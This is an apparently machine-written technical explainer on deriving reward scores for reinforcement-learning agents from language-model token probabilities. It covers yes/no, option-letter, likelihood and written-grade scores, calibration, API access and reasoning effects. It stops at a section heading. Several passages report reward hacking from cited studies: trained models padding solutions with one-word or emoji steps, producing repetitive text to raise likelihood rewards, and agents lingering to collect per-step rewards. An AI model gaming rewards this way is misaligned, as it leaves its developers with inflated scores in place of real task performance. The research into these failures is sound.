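# Extracting reward scores from language-model token probabilities for reinforcement-learning agents

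## Background: why an agent needs a number and where a language model can supply it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, usually produced by a rule that a programmer writes, but for many tasks that rule is hard to write. Large language models can often distinguish actions that look sensible from those that don't, so researchers have begun to use them as a source of reward. The models' output is text, but the agent needs a number. Researchers can get one from the same model in several ways, which can give different numbers for the same action.

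### Reward, return and a robot that makes tea

Suppose a household robot is told to "make a cup of tea". At each moment the kitchen is in some state, for example with the kettle empty and the mug in the cupboard. The robot takes an action, such as filling the kettle or opening the fridge, and the kitchen changes to a new state. An episode is one attempt at the task, which starts with the instruction and ends when the tea is served or time runs out. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

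The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) defines it by its states, its actions, a transition function that gives the next state, a reward function that assigns a number to every transition, and a discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over the steps of an episode, where rₜ is the reward at step t. When γ is below 1, a late reward counts for less than an early one.

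Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for serving a cup and 0 for anything else, and γ is 0.9. If it needs five actions, its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it needs ten, its return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Its return is 0 if it boils the water and then drops the mug, and also 0 if it spends the whole episode opening and closing the fridge.

This is a sparse reward. Every failure earns the same reward, so until the robot happens to make a complete cup of tea, it has no evidence that trying the kettle was better than trying the fridge. Even after a success, it has to work out which of its actions contributed. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) note in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that a reward of 1 for solving the task is simple to define and faithful to the goal, but almost everywhere it gives the learning algorithm no direction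 for adjusting the policy.

A common remedy is reward shaping, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as changing the original reward to include intermediate rewards, so that feedback comes sooner. In the version that Zheng and colleagues use, the agent receives r + β·r_int, where r is the task's own reward, r_int is the intermediate reward and β is a weight. If β is 0.1, scores of 0.9 for filling the kettle and 0.1 for opening the fridge become immediate rewards of 0.09 and 0.01, well before the tea is made. An engineer can write r_int by hand, but that takes knowledge of the task and has to be redone for each new one. A language model already has some of that knowledge from its training text.

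*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares two uses of language models in four domains: choosing an agent's actions directly and supplying rewards to train the agent. When GPT-4o chose actions directly, it did as well as the reward-trained agents only on a set of web-browsing tasks. Language models also did poorly at telling the true next observation, or the true action, from a random one, which may explain part of the gap. The rewards came from a separate model trained on preferences between pairs of observations, so the result supports using language models as judges but does not show which way of reading a number from a single judgement is best.

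A verdict in words can already be turned into a crude number. Zheng and colleagues had a small Llama model label events in the dungeon game NetHack as "helpful" or "unhelpful" and counted these as 1 and 0. These labels don't distinguish degrees, so finding a few gold pieces earns the same reward as finding hundreds. Querying the model also takes a lot of computation. In a training run of two billion steps, the model labelled about 810,000 event descriptions, roughly 0.04% of the number of steps. The other steps had to rely on stored labels or on a smaller model that imitated them. A graded score that takes one short query would ease both problems.

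### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each token, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the token's probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j.

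Suppose the prompt describes the kitchen and asks whether filling the kettle is a good next step. For simplicity, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps", with logits of 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability or "logprob". It is 0 when the probability is 1 and negative when the probability is lower. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), Google's Gemini labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

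The model's judgement therefore has two forms, the output word and the probability distribution behind it. The model may output "Yes" for two different actions but give "Yes" a probability of 0.71 for one and 0.98 for the other. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the general method, which is to put a candidate answer into a template, combine the probabilities that the model assigns at chosen positions into a score, and train a policy by reinforcement learning to raise that score. According to the paper, the score measures consistency with what the model learned in pretraining. Experiments must test whether that consistency agrees with success in the kitchen.

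### Four questions to put to the model

A scoring method is a rule that turns the model's output into one number. With the robot standing in front of an empty kettle, the four methods work as follows:

- For the yes/no score, the prompt asks "Is filling the kettle a good next step?", and the score is the probability of "Yes".
- For the option-letter score, the prompt lists the possible actions as A, B and C and asks "Which is the best next step?", and each action's score is the probability of its letter.
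- For the length-normalized likelihood, the prompt asks "What should the robot do next?", and the score is the average log-probability per token of the wording "fill the kettle" as the answer.
- For the written score, the prompt asks "How good a step is filling the kettle, from 0 to 10?", and the score is the number that the model writes.

*TOPReward* (2026) applies the yes/no score to robotics. A model that takes video as input judges whether a robot's movements so far complete the instruction, and the probability of the token "True" becomes the reward. The model therefore doesn't need to write well-calibrated numbers. *TOPReward* also tested the probability of the instruction's full wording as a reward and found it less effective. Klissarov and colleagues included the written score in their comparison as "Direct Scalar".

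Letter probabilities are relative to the other options in the list, so a mediocre action can score well if the alternatives are worse. Scores based on the likelihood of a wording have a different problem, known as surface-form competition, in which different ways of putting the same idea split the probability between them. For example, any probability the model assigns to "put water in the kettle" is unavailable to "fill the kettle".

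### Calibration and ranking

Scores are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so about 80% of actions scored 0.8 should turn out well. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The evaluator groups actions with similar scores, finds the gap between each group's average score and its share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For example, if three of five actions scored 0.9 succeed and one of five scored 0.3 succeeds, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.2. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly compares the model's reported probabilities for factual claims with how often it is right.

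Other metrics depend only on the order of the scores. AUC (the area under the ROC curve, called AUROC in some papers) is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

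Rank correlation compares two whole orderings and ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). If the true order of four actions is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the scores swap the middle two, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8. Top-1 accuracy is the share of decisions in which the highest-scoring action is the right one. If a robot's top choice is right in two out of three decisions, its top-1 accuracy is 0.67, regardless of how the scores order the other actions.

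Scores can rank actions very well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose that half of all actions succeed, that every success scores 0.52 and that every failure scores 0.51. The AUC is a perfect 1, but a score of 0.52 should mean roughly even odds of success, and here it means certain success. If each value is its own group, the gaps between score and success rate are 0.48 and 0.51, and the ECE is 0.495. If all scores between 0.5 and 0.6 are grouped together, the average score is 0.515, the success rate is 0.5 and the ECE is only 0.015. Interpreting a published ECE therefore requires knowing how the scores were grouped. In the same setting, a model that gives every action a score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0 but an AUC of 0.5, and its scores can't help an agent choose between actions.

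Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, also preserves the ranking of scores. It divides the logits by a constant, and a constant above 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), this improved the calibration of scores from Llama-70B and GPT-4o-mini without changing their ranking. Rounding did more harm, because between 65% and 94% of the raw scores were above 0.99, where storing only four decimals gave many different scores the same value.

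Probabilities often crowd near 0 or 1 in this way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examined the probability of "YES" for three open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems. Depending on the model and problem set, between 68% and 96% of the values were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. At full precision, the values could still mostly be ranked, with no more than two records tied at the cutoff that separated 5% of the records from the rest. Anyone who ranks actions by these probabilities should therefore keep all the decimals.

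### What each method needs, and what interfaces provide in 2026

The written score needs only text, so it works with any model. The yes/no and option-letter scores need the log-probabilities of a few tokens at one position. Commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities usually give only those of the most likely tokens, commonly up to 20, which is enough for yes/no questions. In *Auditing the Judge*, this limit changed the AUC by less than 0.0001, and both verdict tokens fell outside the list in at most 7 of 4,883 records. For lists of options, *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) needed only the option probabilities to compute a score for each option.

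The length-normalized likelihood is harder to obtain because it needs log-probabilities for words that the experimenter chose, not words that the model generated. OpenAI provides log-probabilities only for the model's own replies, so they can't be used to score arbitrary wording. All four methods work for people who run an open-weight model themselves with vLLM, a program for serving these models, because it can return log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt, the entire vocabulary, or a chosen set of label tokens.

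The leading commercial models now give developers less access to token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only with the reasoning effort set to "none", so that the model answers without first working through the problem. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got the log-probability of the chosen token from the earlier GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives often ended in a server error. The chosen token's probability is still enough for a rough yes/no score, since a "No" at 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for "Yes". When the model picks from a longer list of options, developers get only the probability of the option it picked.

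Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, in Dong's guide, but has since withdrawn them from newer models. J_Kvt asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that working code failed from one day to the next. One of them had also lost the feature on Gemini 2.5, although J_Kvt found that it still worked on 2.5 Flash. Published lists are unreliable here. For example, *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented range of up to 20 alternatives for Gemini without distinguishing between versions.

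*LLMbench* (2026) notes that the public interface for Anthropic's Claude models does not expose token probabilities. Developers can't get them by calling Claude through OpenAI's SDK either. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for log-probabilities as ignored and the corresponding response field as always empty. DeepSeek and xAI do return log-probabilities, according to *LLM-FACETS* (2026).

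The broadest count comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which covered OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Azure and Fireworks AI returned 5 per token, xAI 8 and the others 20. Five are usually enough to cover "Yes" and "No", but not a list of ten actions.

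These limits already affect which methods researchers test. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested only methods that read the model's confidence from its text, on the grounds that most production interfaces expose neither token probabilities nor internal states. Anyone who wants a strong proprietary model as the judge will often have to use a written score, while experiments on the other three methods tend to use open-weight models.

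## The four scoring methods in formulas, with one worked example

Each scoring method starts from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next token after a prompt. Below, P(v) is the probability that the model's answer begins with token v, and log is the natural logarithm. The robot's task is still to make a cup of tea, and it can choose between "boil water", "open the fridge" and "switch on the electric kettle". The probabilities in the example are hypothetical.

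### Yes/no score

The prompt names one action and asks whether it is a good next step. Suppose that P(Yes) is 0.60 and P(No) is 0.15. The remaining 0.25 belongs to tokens such as "It" or "Perhaps", which would begin a different sort of reply. Researchers turn these probabilities into a score in three main ways:

- The raw probability is P(Yes), here 0.60.
- The two-way ratio is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), here 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.
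- The log-odds are log(P(Yes) / P(No)), here log 4 = 1.39.

The raw probability that the reply begins with "Yes" depends on the verdict, but also on how likely the model is to open with a verdict at all. The ratio removes the second influence because it is the probability of "Yes" given that the reply begins with one of the two verdicts. This can change a ranking. If a second action has a P(Yes) of 0.45 and a P(No) of 0.05, its raw probability is lower than the first action's, but its ratio is higher, at 0.90. The ratio can mislead when both probabilities are very small. The first action's ratio would still be 0.80 if its P(Yes) were 0.0004 and its P(No) were 0.0001, although the model would then almost certainly reply in some other way. The sum of the two probabilities is therefore worth recording along with the ratio.

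The log-odds and the ratio, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)), always rank actions in the same order but space them differently. Ratios of 0.98 and 0.998 are only 0.018 apart, while their log-odds are 3.89 and 6.21. This wider spacing helps when probabilities crowd near 0 and 1. But log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a few near-certain verdicts can outweigh all the others when an agent adds up its rewards.

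The robotics method *TOPReward* uses the logarithm of a raw probability, log P(True). On 150 successful episodes, this averaged −1.68 when the prompt named the task in the video and −5.04 when it named a different task. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. The score separated right from wrong instructions, although "True" was fairly unlikely even when the instruction was right. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without other scores from the same prompt for comparison.

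To decide whether an attempt succeeded, *TOPReward* uses log-odds instead. It calculates log P(True) − log P(False) at several points in the video and measures how much this difference rises from the first three points to the last three. It then combines the rise with log P(Yes) − log P(No) for the whole video. The method uses "True" as its verdict word because that token's probability differed most between successes and failures. Wrapping the prompt in the usual chat format could make the scores substantially worse.

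A further complication is that a vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "YES", and for the same words with a space in front. *Auditing the Judge* adds up the variants of each verdict before taking the ratio:

score = (sum of P(v) over all "yes" tokens) / (sum of P(v) over all "yes" and "no" tokens)

In the tea example, suppose "yes" and "YES" together have a probability of 0.10 and "no" has 0.05. The totals become 0.70 and 0.20, and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.78. The list of variants needs some care. In the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, a simple rule that accepted any token beginning with "no" matched 765, including "not" and "November". In practice this hardly mattered, since the AUC differed from the result with exact matching by at most about 0.001.

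Keeping only the word and discarding the probability is much more harmful, because the word sorts answers into only two groups and all answers within a group are tied. The same paper compared the judge's sampled verdict, scored as 1 or 0, with the continuous score. For the Qwen2.5 model on school-level mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.58 with the verdict alone and 0.87 with the probability. Across all six combinations of model and problem set, using the verdict alone lowered the AUC by 0.15 to 0.29.

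### Option-letter score

Here the prompt lists all the actions and asks which is best. The score of option i is the probability of its letter divided by the total for all the listed letters:

score(i) = P(letter i) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C))

This is the same as applying the softmax function to the logits of the listed letters alone. Suppose A is "boil water", B is "open the fridge" and C is "switch on the electric kettle", with probabilities of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.54. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives scores of 0.33, 0.07 and 0.60.

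The score estimates the chance that the model will pick an option, given that it picks something from the list, so it depends on the list as well as the action. If the kettle is broken and C is removed, "boil water" rises from 0.33 to 0.83, even though boiling water is no more useful than before. This assumes that A remains five times as likely as B. Overlapping options lower each other's scores. "Boil water" and "switch on the electric kettle" are largely the same idea, so they split a combined score of 0.93, and neither scores more than 0.60.

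Option-letter scores add up to 1, so their average is always one third with three options and one tenth with ten, however good or bad the robot's situation is. They can therefore be used to compare actions within one list, but not to tell whether one situation is better than another.

The method also works with numerals instead of letters. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) showed a model two candidate texts and applied the softmax to the log-probabilities of "1" and "2". They kept the result as a graded preference, such as 0.6 to 0.4, because it conveys more than a bare choice. They also asked each question twice, swapping the candidates the second time, and averaged the results, since a model may favour a position regardless of content.

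The letter probabilities do not always show a graded preference. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a judge that had to answer with a single letter standing for one of four verdicts. The other three letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, so each had a probability below one in ten billion. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of text. An interface that returns only the top 20 tokens could easily omit the other three letters, and even with the full distribution the chosen letter's score would be practically 1.

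### Likelihood of the action's wording

This method needs no verdict. The prompt asks what the robot should do next, and the score comes from the probability of the action's own words as the answer. If the wording has n tokens and pₜ is the probability of token t given the prompt and the tokens before it, then:

sequence likelihood = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

length-normalized likelihood = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

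The product estimates the chance that the model's answer begins with exactly this wording, so it includes longer answers such as "boil water in a pan" unless the calculation also counts an end-of-answer token. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long wordings tend to score badly. The second formula compensates by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the standard choice, adopted because it performed better than the plain product.

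The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is easier to read. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so a low perplexity corresponds to a high score. For the three actions, the results are:

| Action | Token probabilities | Product | Mean log-probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boil water | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.100 | −1.15 | 0.316 |
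| open the fridge | 0.15, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.048 | −1.01 | 0.363 |
| switch on the electric kettle | 0.05, 0.90, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.0097 | −0.93 | 0.396 |

The product ranks "boil water" first, with ten times the score of the kettle answer. Normalizing for length reverses the whole ranking. The kettle answer then comes first because several of its tokens are easy to predict. "Switch", the token that commits the answer to this wording, has a probability of only 0.05, but "on" and "the" follow it almost automatically, and "kettle" is an obvious word after "electric". These predictable tokens raise the average but are little evidence that switching on the kettle is a good idea.

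The same thing would happen if "boil water" had one more token with a probability of 0.90. Its product would fall from 0.100 to 0.090, but its geometric mean would rise from 0.316 to 0.448, so it would rank first even though the action would be the same.

The three products add up to only 0.158. Most of the remaining 0.842 belongs to other answers, some of which express the same ideas in different words, such as "put the kettle on". One correction for this, domain-conditional PMI, divides a wording's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt.

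### Written score

For the written score, the model is prompted to give a grade, and a program reads the number from the reply. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 9, and the digits 6, 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 at the position of the grade. The score is 7 if the software always takes the most likely token. If it samples instead, the score varies between calls, with 7 in 40% of calls and 8 in 35%.

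Where token probabilities are available, the expected score uses all of them:

expected score = sum of k × P(k) over all grades k, divided by the sum of P(k)

In this example, the score is 0.6 + 2.8 + 2.8 + 1.35 = 7.55. The division has no effect because the four probabilities add up to 1, but it matters when some probability goes to tokens that are not grades.

The expected score can separate actions that get the same written grade. Suppose a second action has probabilities of 0.35, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10 for the same four digits. Its most likely grade is also 7, but its expected score is 7.00. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports how often such ties occur when a model grades two texts separately on a nine-point scale. The most likely grades tied in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and in 35% with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In those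 ties, the expected score favoured the text that people preferred 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama. With 99 possible grades instead of nine, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs. Across all the settings tested, the expected score was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If the digit probabilities are the true chances of each grade being correct, the average squared error of a guess g is the variance of the grades plus (mean − g)², so it is smallest when g is the mean. In the tea example, the variance is about 0.75, so the expected squared error is about 0.75 for a guess of 7.55, the mean, and 1.05 for a guess of 7. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *REAL* that the mean of the correct grade, given the prompt and the model's reasoning, also gives the highest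 possible Pearson correlation with the correct grades. The proof is about the true mean, so a model's expected score has this property only to the extent that its digit probabilities are right.

One reason they may be wrong is that models favour some numbers whatever they are grading. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this by asking models for random numbers. If a model had no favourites, all the numbers would be equally likely. Their correction adds a term to the logit of each number y:

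corrected logit = logit + λ × (log U − log P_random(y))

U is the equal share each number should get, P_random(y) is the share y actually got, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If a model asked for a random digit picks 7 with probability 0.30 and splits the rest equally among the other nine digits, a correction with λ at 1 divides the weight of 7 by three and raises the other weights by about 29%. The most likely grade in the tea example then changes from 7 to 8, while the expected score rises only from 7.55 to 7.78.

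In tests with five open-weight models, a version of the correction that also included the grading instructions raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity and from 0.34 to 0.38 for the coherence of summaries. It made almost no difference for the helpfulness of chatbot answers (0.13 to 0.14), where an older method that estimates the bias from an empty input did better.

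In some vocabularies "10" consists of two tokens, "1" and "0", so on a ten-point scale the probability of "1" combines the worst grade with the best. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by allowing only the digits 0 to 9. The scale also has to suit the learning algorithm. Lee and colleagues used the expected score directly as a reward, after converting it from a scale of 1 to 10 to a range from −1 to 1. With a linear conversion, 7.55 becomes 0.46.

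### What each number estimates

The four methods put different questions to the model, and the answers differ even if its knowledge of kitchens is perfect.

The yes/no score measures the model's confidence that an action helps, not how much it helps. Moving the mug a little closer to the kettle is almost certainly helpful, so it might score 0.99. A risky shortcut with a 70% chance of finishing the task at once might score 0.70, although it could help far more. The option-letter score similarly measures confidence that one option is better than another. If the kettle is certain to be ten seconds faster than a pan, the kettle can score close to 1 and the pan close to 0, the same scores they could get if the pan were useless.

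The model grades the size of the benefit directly, but the expected score mixes size with uncertainty. An action certain to deserve a 7 and one equally likely to deserve a 5 or a 9 both get an expected score of 7. Wang and colleagues tested a cautious variant that subtracts a measure of how far the grades spread below the mean. Under this variant, the first action still scores 7, but the second drops to 5.59. With the digit probabilities from the tea example, the score falls from 7.55 to 6.95. The variant was slightly more accurate than the plain expected score in three of four tests without prior reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B on one set of preferences, for example, its accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 79.3% for the plain score.

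The wording of the question matters for the same reason. An observer can check the answer to "If the robot fills the kettle now, will it go on to serve the tea?" but not to "Is filling the kettle a good next step?" If the only reward is 1 for serving the tea and γ is 1, the probability that the robot goes on to serve the tea equals the expected return after filling the kettle. A yes/no score can therefore serve as an estimate of the expected return, which the agent needs, provided that the question is about success. The accuracy of that estimate has to be measured.

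### Typical wording and useful actions

The likelihood of a wording is furthest from what the agent needs. Models learn these probabilities from text, so a high probability reflects what people are likely to write. Holtzman and colleagues point out that this differs from what is plausible or possible, because people don't report everything that happens. Instructions for making tea seldom mention opening the cupboard or picking up the kettle, because readers know to do this, but the robot has to do both. Describing the kitchen in the prompt shifts the probabilities towards the situation at hand, but a stock phrase such as "boil water" still starts with an advantage unrelated to this kitchen.

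A related problem appeared when *TOPReward* tried scoring a robot's video by the likelihood of the instruction, computed as the sum of the log-probabilities of the instruction's words given the video. *TOPReward* attributes the weaker results to words becoming likely as soon as the objects they name are visible. If the instruction is "peel the apple" and there is an apple on the table, "apple" gets a high probability whether or not the robot has peeled it. A yes/no question about completion avoids this because the instruction is already in the prompt and only the answer's probability is scored.

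A likelihood score becomes a worse measure of usefulness when a learning algorithm optimizes it. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained language models to answer requests with added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. When they directly rewarded the average log-probability of the response to the request, the models began producing highly predictable text, such as repeated phrases, which raised the likelihood of the responses without improving their quality.

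Likelihood had a more limited but still useful role in the same experiments. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response given the request and the constraint depends on how well it meets the constraint and how likely it is as a response to the request alone. A program can check the first but doesn't measure the second. When Yoon and colleagues used only the program's check as the reward, average quality over five model settings fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 10.

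Their solution encourages the model to keep the likelihood of its responses within a range. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The average log-probabilities of these two answers, both calculated from the request alone, normally set the lower and upper limits of the range. A response inside the range earns a small bonus if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range earns only the ordinary reward for meeting constraints, and one above it earns nothing, since such a high likelihood suggests repetition. With this reward, average quality was 4.59, slightly above the starting point, but the success rate on the constraints rose more slowly, from 27% to 35%, compared with 45% when the program's check was the only reward.

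These models were writing text. A robot that picks from a fixed list of actions can't raise its score by repeating phrases within an action, but it can still learn to prefer the actions with the most predictable names. A very low likelihood may be a reasonable warning that an action makes no sense, such as "pour the fridge". Likelihood is much weaker evidence for ranking the sensible actions.

### What reasoning before the verdict changes

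The formulas so far apply when the model answers immediately, but many judges write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before giving a verdict. Lee and colleagues asked the model to explain which text was better, added the explanation to the prompt, and then read the probabilities of "1" and "2". They found that reasoning consistently improved agreement with human preferences. However, the probability of the verdict then depends on the explanation as well as the question.

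If r is one possible piece of reasoning, the overall probability of a yes is:

P(Yes) = sum over all r of P(r) × P(Yes given r)

Suppose that 80% of the explanations the model might write conclude that filling the kettle is a good step, and 20% conclude that it isn't. After a favourable explanation P(Yes) is 0.99, and after an unfavourable one it is 0.01. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.79. A single run gives either 0.99 or 0.01, because the uncertainty is now in which explanation the model writes rather than in the verdict that follows it.

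In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model compared pairs of chatbot responses against written principles, and its preferences served as training targets for another model. When the first model wrote a chain of thought before choosing, its probabilities were typically close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated, because the reasoning usually stated outright which option was better. The researchers clamped every probability to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, because otherwise the trained model learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping limits the damage from false certainty but cannot restore the lost information, since 0.65 and 0.99 both become 0.6.

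Reasoning before answering also narrows the spread of grades. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grades for a single text, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.103 when the model answered directly and 0.039 when it reasoned first. With so little spread, the expected score is almost the same as the most likely grade and loses most of its advantage over it. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the reasoning raised the accuracy of the expected score from 72.7% to 79.3%, but that of the most likely grade only from 69.6% to 72.2%.

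The most direct test of the mechanism is *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), which studied models that answer questions about images. It used the probability of the answer's tokens as a measure of confidence. Reasoning increased confidence for right and wrong answers alike, which made confidence less useful for telling them apart. The increase depended on how often the reasoning had already mentioned the answer, and length did not explain it, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

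To check this, they took 3,900 cases in which the reasoning contained the final answer, blanked out every mention of it, and recalculated the answer's probability. They measured the effect with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the scores rank every wrong answer below every right one and about 0 if the scores are random. The ratio was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Blanking out the answer raised it to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The difference was less clear on mathematical questions, where removing random tokens also did considerable harm, perhaps because it broke up the argument.

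*Cherry-pick Override* reaches the same conclusion about judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict in words. The reasoning has already determined the verdict, and the verdict token only repeats it. A low probability for another verdict is therefore no evidence that this alternative was absent from the reasoning. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes measuring confidence over the reasoning and excluding the final answer, whose tokens can have high probabilities even when the reasoning is poor.

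A simpler remedy, which follows from the formula above, is to generate several chains of thought and average the results. If eight of ten runs answer "Yes" and two answer "No", the score is 0.8, and no token probabilities are needed. Welch and colleagues tested a similar measure, the share of ten answers that agree with the majority. On visual mathematics problems, its prediction rejection ratio rose from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.68 with it, while the ratio for the token probabilities fell from 0.43 to 0.22. However, every score requires ten full chains of thought, which is a lot of computation for an agent that takes millions of steps.

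They also tried a yes/no question about the finished answer, which takes much less computation. It did not show the general rise in confidence. The ratio improved from 0.47 to 0.56 on the mathematics problems but fell from 0.71 to 0.31 on identifying breeds of cats and dogs.

Leaving out the reasoning keeps the probabilities graded, but it can make the verdicts worse. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when they were not allowed to reason. On the harder of two test sets, the consistency of the smaller Qwen3-30B worsened by 52%, while that of DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Wang and colleagues found an even larger effect when small models had to say which of two texts was better. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on one set of preferences fell from 75% to 33%, which is worse than guessing. When the same model graded each text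 separately without reasoning, its expected score was 82% accurate. If a small judge has to answer directly, asking it about one action at a time is therefore safer than asking for a comparison.

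## What errors in the score do to the learned policy, in theory

Every scoring method produces some error. The effect on the learned policy depends on the kind of error and on how the learning algorithm uses the score. Some errors only slow learning, while others give a bad policy the highest expected return, so further training pushes the agent toward that policy.

### Scale, constants and the agent that lingers

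Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor multiplies every return by that factor, so the best policy stays the best. But when scores supplement the task's own reward, as in r + β·r_int, doubling only the scores has the same effect as doubling β, which can change the best policy.

Adding a positive constant c to the reward at every step raises the undiscounted return of a T-step episode by cT. This makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it favours long ones. Suppose the robot earns 1 for serving tea, plus a yes/no score that averages 0.6 per step. Serving the tea in five steps earns 5 × 0.6 + 1 = 4, while wandering for 50 steps without serving it earns 30. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the returns are 3.1 and 6.0, so wandering still earns more. The scores may be accurate despite this, since each step may have a 60% chance of being useful.

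Log-probabilities have the opposite effect because they are never positive. If each step adds a reward of −0.5, serving the tea in five steps gives a return of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, while smashing the mug on the first step gives −0.5 if that ends the episode. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a minimal test for both biases, in which an agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so a learner with a bias towards ending episodes does well only in the second. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with always-positive rewards failed in every environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit.

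The same thing happens when a model scores reasoning steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for each reasoning step. The model learned to write many short, useless steps, some just a single word or an emoji. One such solution had a return of 146, while accuracy fell below that of a model trained with only the correct-answer reward. Two changes stabilized training. One subtracted a threshold from each step's score and capped the result at zero, and the other rewarded differences between the scores of adjacent steps.

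Averaging the scores over the steps is not enough to fix this. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward, and models split simple operations into needless sub-steps to raise the share of correct ones. Conversely, in *Stop Summation* (2025), a baseline penalized solutions with more steps, and the model eventually wrote everything as a single step.

Scores learned from comparisons are especially prone to being off by a constant, because adding the same constant to every score leaves comparisons between equally long segments unchanged, so the data cannot determine it. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined loops, which are sequences of actions that lead back to the same state. An undiscounted agent can repeat a loop forever if the loop's total score is positive, and will always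 finish if every loop's total is negative, even when it should carry on. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, they compared using the scores as rewards with choosing the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted the better approach in 73 of them.

### The same ranking can lead to a different policy

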